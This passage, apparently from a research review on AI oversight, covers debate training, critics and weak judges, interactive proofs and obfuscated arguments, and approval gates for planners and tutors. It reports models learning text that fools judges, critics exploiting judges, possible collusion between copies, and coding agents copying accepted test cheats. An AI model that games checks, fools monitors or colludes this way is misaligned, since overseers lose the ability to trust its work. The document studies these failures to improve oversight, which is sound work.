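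For each problem, the model writes a solution. The same model, with different instructions, then writes a critique. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solution gets a reward of 0.75 and the critique gets 0.25. Training adjusts the model in both roles, so the critic always knows as much as the solver. The judge solves about 67% of the problems by itself. The model starts slightly below that rate and soon exceeds it.

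Developers need the critic only during training. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that once people are using the model, they would keep only its first solution.

On problems outside the training set, accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the model trained against the judge alone and 74.7% when it also faced the critic. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. The critic therefore recovered this share of the accuracy lost by relying on a fallible judge:

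(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% is rough because the 77.3% comes from a single training run. The same gain would be a 66% recovery if that run's score were 75.85%, the bottom of the researchers' 95% range. The two-point gain comes from four runs with the critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic's peak is really higher, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

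### Accuracy after the peak

The two-point difference matters less than what happened after the peak. Accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, but without it accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they would get the baseline's 72.6% only if they happened to stop training at the right time. If they trained for longer, the model would get worse, and they couldn't tell from the reward because it would still be rising.

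The judge's MCC fell steadily without the critic and held up much longer with it. Without the critic, the solutions began to include text aimed at the judge instead of the problem. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checking became superficial.

The judge was the same model throughout, and only what it read changed. The result resembles capture, since the judge came to repeat the solver's reasoning. But it didn't develop over a long relationship, because the judge saw each problem afresh.

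Tricks that work on a judge also seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, performance on new problems fell much more for the model that learned from true answers than for the one that learned to please the judge. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

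The model trained more slowly with the critic than without it, which weakens the comparison. To keep training with the critic stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solutions. A model that changes more slowly will take longer to learn how to fool a judge. A baseline trained at the same pace would show how much of the stability came from the critic. Accuracy with the critic did level off about 40% of the way through training, rather than still rising slowly at the end, which counts somewhat against slower training as the explanation.

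### Limiting the critic

In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. This makes sense, because if the critic wins whether or not the solution is right, a right solution earns no more reward than a wrong one and the solver has nothing to learn from.

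The researchers then told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward when it went over. Training went about equally well with all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The limits balanced the contest, but the critic still mixed real objections with superficial attempts to sway the judge. The limits also have a drawback, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

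Instructions had much less effect than rewards. The researchers told some critics that their first duty was to the truth and that they should confirm correct solutions. They told others to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both groups behaved the same way and rarely conceded. In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode this instruction too, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

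This points to a risk for question-only checks, whose restrictions are mostly instructions. A questioner rewarded in training only for getting plans changed may start giving advice as soon as advice works better than questions. Its developer would need to penalise advice, much as Kenton and colleagues penalised extra words.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The model learned to fool this judge sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critique brought accuracy nearly back to the level the normal judge reached with a critique alone. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

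Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a similar, concurrent experiment by another group. In that experiment, solutions also became more accurate, but the critic learned to defeat the judge with spurious objections, so the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other group's model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this led that group to restrict the model's reasoning artificially. Both experiments indicate that a critic rewarded for winning will exploit the judge unless something prevents it.

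### Whether the critic needs training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training without changing any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in coding, formal proof and visual puzzles, then 50 critiques of every solution. A weaker judge scored each pair. The group simulated training the solver by choosing the best-scoring of several solutions, and training the critic by choosing the most damaging of several critiques.

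On the coding and proof problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best eventually lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this effect, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques worked no better overall than using an ordinary one. Kenton and colleagues found nearly the opposite in preliminary tests, where training against a fixed critic worked no better than training without one. *RLAC* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that, in training models to write factual text and code, critics that keep learning do better than fixed ones.

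The experiments may disagree because they put different amounts of pressure on the solver. Training can produce a tactic that the model would never have tried and carry it over from one problem to the next, while choosing among 20 solutions can't do either. An ordinary critic may therefore be good enough until the solver learns to get past it, a possibility that Arcadia Alignment also raises. Training both sides doesn't guarantee success, though. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in a related form of debate, and neither side clearly improved.

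One of the coding problems shows how much a judge's estimate can depend on the critique. A walker starts at the centre of a star with N arms, each M steps long, and moves at random. The program has to calculate the average number of steps the walker takes to visit every point. One solution used the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1), guessed from a single example. A weak critique gave 6 steps for two arms of length 1, which matched the formula, and the judge put the chance that the solution was right at 59%. A stronger critique gave 4 steps for the same case, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

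The correct figure is 5. The first step takes the walker to the end of one arm. Every two steps after that take it back to the centre and out again, with a 50% chance of reaching the other arm, so it needs 4 more steps on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula is wrong, but its own figure was also wrong, and the judge accepted that figure.

A questioner could have exposed the same fault by asking a willing planner what the program and a simulation each give for two arms of length 1.

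### A critic that knows no more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied when an untrained critic helps. A strong model solved a problem, and the same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Their follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics problems.

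The table shows the judges' macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Subject | Strong model / judge | Solution only | Solution and solver's defence | Solution and one critique | Critique and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
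| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

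Elasky and colleagues mainly compare debate with the solver's one-sided defence, and against that, debate significantly improved balanced accuracy, a similar measure, in five of the eight rows. But a judge that sees only the solution is a better baseline for deciding whether to add a critic, and against that baseline one critique clearly helped in only four rows. In mathematics, the solver's defence made all three judges worse, so the gpt-oss critic only offset that harm. This is another reason to keep a planner's arguments away from the agent that approves its plans.

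Rebuttals added almost nothing, so a developer who only wants a better verdict can usually stop after one critique.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. On the coding problems, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at telling solutions apart than its judge was alone, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. These judges also did less checking when they had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one.

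The two conditions held or failed together in all five of the original pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Even the judges that benefited may mostly have followed the critic, since their scores came within 3 points of the critic's own. A judge that follows its critic closely is only as reliable as the critic. In Elasky and colleagues' follow-up, the judge paired with the larger Qwen model had a recall (the share of cases it correctly identified) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which may explain part of the drop.

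These critics had no reason to mislead, because they could agree with the solver and earned nothing by winning. A commenter on the follow-up objected that this setup is a grader with extra help rather than a debate. When experts have to defend assigned sides, a judge can get worse even if both experts are more capable than the judge. This happened when Sonnet 4 was the judge in Carro and colleagues' debates.

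A critic that knows the truth may also struggle to convince a judge of it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

### A questioner weaker than its planner

A questioner weaker than its planner may well fail the first of Elasky and colleagues' conditions. If it is no better than the agent or person making the final decision at telling sound plans from faulty ones, its opinion adds little to that decision. It may even do harm if the decision-maker stops checking because a questioner has already given an opinion.

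The condition applies only to verdicts, though, and a willing planner doesn't need one from the questioner. As in the database example, a questioner can help find a mistake without knowing whether the plan is sound. A weak questioner can therefore be useful even if it shouldn't decide which plans go ahead.

For an approval gate, a developer could give a second copy of the planner read-only access to the files and have it dispute the planner's answers. If the planner said that the backup had succeeded every night, this critic could quote the line showing that backup-01 is on the old server. The questioner would then judge between two agents that both have the backup's location, and a program could verify the quotation.

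Most of the evidence for critics doesn't test this arrangement. The judges in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment were less capable than the solver, but they could read the whole problem and solution, though not the solver's private reasoning. The closest test of a judge without access is *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), in which the judge saw only the passages of a story that the debaters chose to quote. Training the debaters against each other made the judge more accurate. Nobody seems to have tried this with plans and hidden files.

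A copy of the planner may also be a poor opponent because it is likely to share the planner's blind spots, and if the planner is hiding something, the copy may help to hide it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, and that already somewhat misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. They therefore recommend training models to debate before relying on debate to catch bad behaviour. A critic from a different developer might be less likely to collude, but it would need to be good enough to find the planner's mistakes.

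If the planner cooperates, the critic doesn't have to be an opponent. Caddie, the small advice-writing critic, learned from rewards for advice that helped an agent. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes a similar method that trains the critic alongside the agent, so the feedback stays up to date as the agent improves. Training them together might help a weak questioner keep up with a stronger planner, but the developer would need to measure improvement by whether the plan worked. If another model judged the revised plan instead, both agents could learn to produce plans that only look better.

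## Interactive proofs, where questions alone are enough

When a planner controls what its questioner sees, one remedy is a critic with access to the files. Another is to ask questions that only a truthful planner can reliably answer. Computer scientists have studied such questions since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The verifier corresponds to the questioner and the prover to the planner.

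A weak verifier can catch a far stronger liar this way, but only under conditions that few plans meet in full.

### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of labelled points, some of them joined by lines. Suppose one graph joins A, B, C and D in a row, and another joins A to each of the other three. Both graphs have three lines, but relabelling the points can't turn one into the other, because A is on three lines in the second graph and no point in the first is on more than two. It can be much harder to tell whether two larger graphs are the same except for their labels.

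Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs are different. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of them, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are different, the prover can work out the answer every time. If they are the same graph relabelled, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so even an all-powerful prover can only guess. The verifier rejects the claim after one wrong answer, so a lying prover survives 20 rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

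The coin has to be secret, because a prover that saw it could pass every round without looking at the graphs. Some other interactive proofs let the prover see each coin toss, but only after it has committed to its earlier answers. If the prover knew every question in advance, it could write out all its answers, and questioning it would add nothing to a written report.

### What the verifier can be sure of

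Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definition of a valid proof system. It has two parts:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, the verifier accepts it from an honest prover with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does.

In the graph test, ε_c is 0 and ε_s is 2⁻²⁰ after 20 rounds. Soundness is a much stronger guarantee than a good experimental result because it limits how often a wrong answer is accepted, however skilled the liar is. In consultancy, by contrast, judges accepted more wrong answers when the expert was more persuasive.

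The theorem IP = PSPACE establishes that the yes-or-no problems a verifier can check in a reasonable time by questioning a prover (IP) are the same ones a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). "Reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. These problems include whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Solving such a problem might take longer than the age of the universe, but a verifier could check a powerful prover's answer quickly. If the prover could send only one message and the verifier could ask nothing, the verifier could check only claims that have short written proofs.

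But the verifier in the graph test has both graphs, though it lacks computing power. It can shuffle one of them to make up a question whose answer it already knows. A questioner that has seen only the plan has no access to the artifacts, so it usually can't do this.

The test also works only because the prover can't predict the right reply and because "these graphs are different" has an exact meaning. The claim "this migration is safe" has no exact meaning. A developer can replace part of it with exact claims, such as "no disk on the old server holds a backup", but no list of such claims will settle whether the company should move its database at all.

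### Questions with known answers

A developer could give a questioner a few known answers without letting it open any files. Suppose the company has 20 backup volumes, and a program tells the questioner where five randomly chosen ones are. The questioner then asks the planner for the location of all 20. If the planner lies about eight, the questioner has a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. If it lies about only one, the chance is 25%. The questioner is therefore likely to catch a planner that lies often, but unlikely to catch one that lies only about the fault.

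In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person can rely on checks like these. In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser compares randomly chosen requirements with fixed records. If there are J requirements, each check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing a faulty schedule. Questions asked only for clarification can guide later checks, but they don't count as evidence.

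Random checks are a poor way to find a single fault. If a schedule breaks one of 50 requirements, the organiser needs 149 independent random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, while checking every requirement takes 50. If the schedule breaks ten requirements, 14 random checks are enough.

More checks also mean more chances to reject a good schedule by mistake. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and mistakes are independent, a good schedule has only about a 75% chance of passing all 14. Zhang and colleagues allow for such mistakes, and their guarantee requires an estimate of the error rate.

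Two of their rules would suit an approval gate. The reviewer rejects the claim if the rounds run out before enough checks have passed, so a prover gains nothing by stalling. The reviewer may let the conversation suggest questions, but each round must include a random check with a probability fixed in advance. This would give some protection against capture, because a planner that won over the questioner still couldn't steer the random checks away from the weak part of the plan.

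The evidence from models is limited. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, one model questioned another about difficult exam questions. Answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. The questioning model rejected most wrong answers when the other model was told to defend them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which tests the same kind of questioning, assumes that the prover is defending its real best answer. It warns that if the prover is strategic, surviving the questions could be a useless or even misleading sign.

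### Asking the same thing twice

A questioner that knows none of the answers can still check whether the planner's answers agree. It could ask, "Which machine holds backup-01?" and later, "Which disks go offline when we shut down the old server?" The two questions concern the same fact, but the second doesn't mention backups. If the planner says backup-01 is on separate storage and then lists it among the disks going offline, at least one answer is wrong.

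A planner that remembers its first lie can repeat it in another form. The check is stronger if the questioner questions separate copies of the planner that can't communicate. In theory, two provers who can't communicate during questioning let a verifier check more problems than one prover does, even if the two agree on a strategy beforehand.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used this idea to improve debates between people about physics problems. Dishonest debaters had been avoiding awkward questions by pretending not to understand them, or by changing what they meant. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if someone challenges the first part, and 5 and 7 if someone challenges the second. Each defence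 sounds fine alone, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

Their remedy, called cross-examination, lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved just after it made a statement. The copy isn't told which part of the argument is under attack. If it says 5 belongs to both ranges, the double counting is obvious, and if it says 5 belongs to only one, the other part of the argument fails. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent something definite to attack, or risk contradicting itself.

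Developers can easily save a copy of a model, but Barnes and colleagues had to imitate this with teams of two people. They write that cross-examination seems to help in practice. This is encouraging, but it isn't a measured result for models.

Contradictions are also an imperfect sign of dishonesty, because honest models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask its question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest planner gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, asking ten times has a 40% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. A questioner should therefore report every answer it received, not just the worst.

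Agreement among copies of one planner is even weaker evidence, because they can all make the same mistake, or tell the same lie if it is already in the plan they have all read.

### Letting an opponent choose the question

The verifier in the graph test chooses its question by flipping a coin. In a debate, an opponent can point the judge to the step that needs checking, which greatly reduces how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the debate and the original input, counted together, that a judge must read to decide a question correctly.

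Suppose one debater writes out every step of a long calculation, where each step combines two earlier bits into a new one. The other debater names a step that it says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, the two bits that went into it and the bit that came out, then checks that step alone. If the calculation has s steps, then

bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a calculation of about a million steps, this limit is 23 bits, and for a trillion steps it is only 43. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any question debate can settle efficiently requires reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. They write that a million-bit input needs only around 20, however complex the problem. This is closer to the minimum, because they also prove that a question depending on every bit of an n-bit input requires at least log₂ n bits, which is about 20 when n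 is a million.

For a plan, a critic with access to the files could point the judge to the one line it needs to read, so the judge wouldn't have to question the planner to find it. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the opponent always finds the wrong step if there is one. Nobody has shown that debates between real models need so little reading.

### A flaw that nobody can find

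*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that this assumption fails in practice. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither knows where. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

A simple example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, because it has no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements must be false, but it would have to find a factor to know which, and that may be far too hard. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because it looks so unlike an honest argument. But they built less obvious versions for all the physics questions they studied.

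They also give a general recipe for defending a false conclusion F. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Together these claims imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. The debater can then keep splitting the claims in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks 100 different claims at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

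This is a serious problem for a questioner because the planner doesn't have to lie. It hasn't found the flaw either, so it can answer nearly every question correctly. Questions with known answers and repeated questions are designed to catch false statements, but the only false statement here may be the one nobody has found.

The questioner also can't reject every plan that might contain a hidden flaw. A long, correct argument also has many steps that could each be wrong, and a dishonest opponent can say, "There must be a mistake somewhere." Whether or not the argument is flawed, the judge sees a long argument, hears one side doubt it, and finds nothing wrong in the steps it checks. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false. They think many important decisions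 can't be justified by such arguments.

### Giving every step a probability

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into a few smaller claims, and the opponent, now called the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. At the end, a person judges one small claim. The prover gets an initial reward for agreeing with the estimator about the original claim, and earns any further reward only if it was right about the direction of the estimator's errors.

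Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each part a one-in-four chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimator is off by only a quarter. If the prover repeats this, the error falls to about a sixteenth. The prover can't point to any badly wrong estimate, so it earns very little, and the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

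But the estimator can use the same tactic against a correct argument. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. If the estimator assumes that exactly one step will fail and gives each step a 5% chance of being the one, it can imply that the plan is certain to fail. An honest prover can show only that each estimate is off by 5 percentage points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being different from its true value,

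chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ·ε

A low ρ means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse that conclusion, so ρ is 4. By the same definition, the 20-step plan has ρ = 20, because a failure at any step can ruin it. For the claim that the company's data will survive, ρ is 1 if any one of three good backups would be enough.

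This suggests that the method is better suited to claims with a lot of overlapping evidence than to ordinary plans, in which most steps have to work. It also gives planners a reason to add redundancy, which makes a plan safer to carry out and easier to defend.

The guarantee also requires that the prover know the answers to the smaller claims and that the estimator have somewhat more computing power than the prover. The extra power needed grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and only if training reaches the outcome that the theory predicts. If an argument isn't stable, the method errs towards rejecting it, so an honest prover may lose but a dishonest one shouldn't win. The first version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem, which the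 current version corrects with a new definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes two of these limits. The opponent can now win by showing that the prover's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise the opponent picks a smaller claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the published papers support a claim, when no more than half do. At least a quarter of the papers it cites must then fail to support the claim, so each random pick has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one of these. Eleven picks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false citation could reverse the result, so the opponent would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the prover loses because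 its argument relies on such a narrow margin.

This version works on each question and makes honesty the best strategy for both sides, whatever the other side does. But if checking one paper means starting another debate about it, the chance of reaching a flaw shrinks at every level. With ρ = 4, it may be only 1 in 1,024 after five levels. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgements as a black box. Both methods deal with obfuscated arguments by rejecting any argument in which a small flaw could hide, so they also reject some correct ones.

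### Training models as provers and verifiers

Real models don't follow the strategies in these proofs unless someone trains them to, and such training has had mixed results. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) trained a prover and a verifier together, and found setups in which the verifier learned to check proofs reliably. In that design, the prover sends one message and the verifier asks no questions.

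Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions. In their first experiment, small neural networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were the same graph relabelled. The verifier was too weak to solve every case alone, but it became almost perfect at recognising valid cases when it could question a stronger prover. It didn't improve when the prover sent only one message. This is good evidence that the questions helped, though the task has an easy strategy, which is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other.

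The second experiment was closer to real work. GPT-4o-mini had to judge whether a program met its specification, and it could question the stronger GPT-4o. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After training, questioning either one prover or two separate ones raised accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone.

Some of that gain may reflect a poor baseline. The verifier trained alone had learned to reject too many programs, and its accuracy rose considerably when the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the right answers during training. The verifier could also read the program, so the experiment doesn't show how well questions work when the verifier can't read it.

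In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used the single-message design to train provers and verifiers over several rounds. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues add that the training made solutions easier for people to check in a limited time. That would be useful in a planner even if nobody questioned the planner.

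Prover-estimator debate has done worse so far. Guan and Hou used it to train their small models on questions about long passages and found no clear improvement. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. In a sample debate, the estimator had the passage, but its probabilities stayed near 50%.

Guan and Hou argue that model size isn't the only cause, but they tested only small models, so they can't rule out that it is. They don't think the result refutes the theory. Their debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments, so it remains unknown whether the method stops a capable model from hiding a flaw.

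## Approval gates that students and agents try to pass without doing the work

Many students already try to get past automated tutors, whereas few developers train a planner to fool its questioner. The two cases are similar because a student or a planner can save effort by writing whatever the tutor or questioner will accept. Researchers call this behavior gaming the system, and *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) links it to lower grades and less learning. Unlike most tutors, a questioner has no correct answer to compare the plan with.

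### A tutor that students can't talk round

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university courses on data structures. The tutor has eight levels of help, from encouragement through a leading question to the full solution. Before each reply, an ordinary program with no language model in it sets the highest level allowed, based on the student's record of mastery and whether an exam is in progress. The program never reads the student's words, so a student can't raise the limit by claiming that a teaching assistant has allowed the answer.

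Other components check the reply itself. A second program removes solution code, and a separate model judges risky replies without seeing the student's message. When a student submits code, the system can run it against tests, and the result overrides any model's assessment of whether the code is correct. In the database example, a program's report of which machine holds backup-01 would override the planner's statement and the questioner's assessment.

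Students can still influence the limit somewhat. A small model labels each message, and a student who shares code is entitled to at least a description of the approach in words. The program also allows more help to students with lower mastery. Students can't edit their mastery records, but they could lower them by answering badly on purpose. A gate that is easier on planners with good records would have a similar weakness, since a planner could build a good record on easy plans.

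Pisan tested the tutor with scripted students. One was honest but stuck, one kept demanding the code, one made false excuses, and one tried to override the tutor's instructions. Pisan wanted the judge to send back at most 5% of the replies to honest students, and wanted a stronger model's audit to find at least 95% of replies within the limit.

| Run | Replies to honest students sent back | Replies within the limit |
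|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 54% (about 77% after correcting the audit) |
| Second | 43% | 96% |
| Third | 0% | 96% |
| Final | 0% | 100% |

The first audit was too harsh because the auditing model didn't have the course material and so treated genuine citations as unsupported. Later failures were subtler. The tutor invented citations and named a bug directly when it was supposed to ask a leading question. In the final system, no scripted student received solution code or passed an exam by trickery.

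Each run had only about two dozen turns, and Pisan had been using the same scripts to fix the system. A tutor that broke its limit in one reply out of ten would still have an 8% chance of getting through 24 turns without a breach. The results show the design can resist known tricks, but not how well it would handle students who invent new ones.

Real students can also avoid the questions by using another chatbot. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), 7 of the 30 students (23%) whose assistant asked guiding questions and could see the problem also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. The difference could be due to chance. A planner usually can't switch to another questioner, but it may be able to wait for the discussion to reach its maximum length, as in *Socrates*.

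### Real learners and short answers

Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, had 131 adults solve three Python problems, each with a different tutor. One tutor could only ask questions until the learner said they were giving up or a set number of rounds had passed. It gave the full answer in 21 of 131 sessions (16%). Another tutor also started with questions, but gave stronger hints when the learner was stuck and then revealed one decision at a time. It gave the full answer in 8 sessions (6%).

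Some of those learners may have typed that they were giving up just to get the answer. Hou and colleagues can't tell from the logs, but they suggest that with the second tutor, answering the question was easier than saying they gave up. They also cite a classroom study in which pupils with a question-only agent went from giving minimal replies to refusing to reply.

The second tutor reduced its help whenever a learner seemed to have resolved a difficulty. Hou and colleagues counted how often it later had to tell the learner a decision that was still open when it reduced its help. This happened for 30% of open decisions after a full explanation, 20% after a bare assurance such as "it's fine", and 65% after a reply about a different decision, though the 65% figure is based on only 20 decisions. They conclude that a tutor should check whether a reply addresses the question, not how much effort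 it shows.

This is good advice for a tutor, but a planner trying to get approval could easily exploit it. The learners needed a working program to finish, and everyone in the analysis got one. Many of their assurances were therefore probably true. A planner can say the backup is fine whether or not it is. Its answer addresses the right question, but the questioner also needs something it can check.

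### A gate that counts substantive replies

del Giglio (2026), in *A Socratic AI Writing Tutor That Withholds Draft Text*, describes a tutor for people writing medical papers. It asks guiding questions and refuses to draft any text until a second model has judged three of the author's replies to be substantive.

Nobody seems to have tested the gate with empty or padded replies. Del Giglio demonstrated the gate on a fictional study of liver cancer treatment, and the tutor refused requests to write the paper outright. But Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both the tutor's messages and the trainee's. The gate opened for the trainee's replies even though no person had thought about the study, so the demonstration shows how a student could get past it with a second chatbot.

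An author can also get past a fixed count by repeatedly sending empty replies. Suppose the judging model wrongly accepts one empty reply in five, and rejected replies carry no penalty. The author will then unlock the draft after an average of 15 empty replies. If a questioner outputs a marker to approve a plan, a planner could likewise send empty replies until the marker appears. Like the regular hearings that officials gave to doubters about Vietnam, a count of replies shows that a discussion took place, but not that anyone changed the plan.

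### What agents learn from an accepted cheat

Agents can also learn from each other how to pass a gate without doing the work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. It cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer for that test, which its instructions forbade. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated about 7% of the time when working alone.

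Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may overstate the effect, because agents were more likely to see a cheat on problems that had already tempted their teammates. When Vaid controlled the record's contents, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

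Rejecting a cheat did little to stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, cheating fell only from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat and penalised the teammate. Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, and that the record also shows them a method that passes the test, which they can copy even if the reviewer rejected it.

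A wrong approval can therefore lead to many more faults than the one it lets through. If ten GPT-4.1 agents read the record, one accepted cheat raises the expected number of cheats from about 1 to nearly 9. Warnings also work much better before the approval than after it. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't say whether the cheat had passed, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted.

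The habit of cheating can carry over to new work. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Restarting the planner, as *Socrates* does, might reduce this effect if the new planner can't read the old approvals. Using a stronger planner may not help, since Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that small open models could induce stronger commercial ones to cheat.

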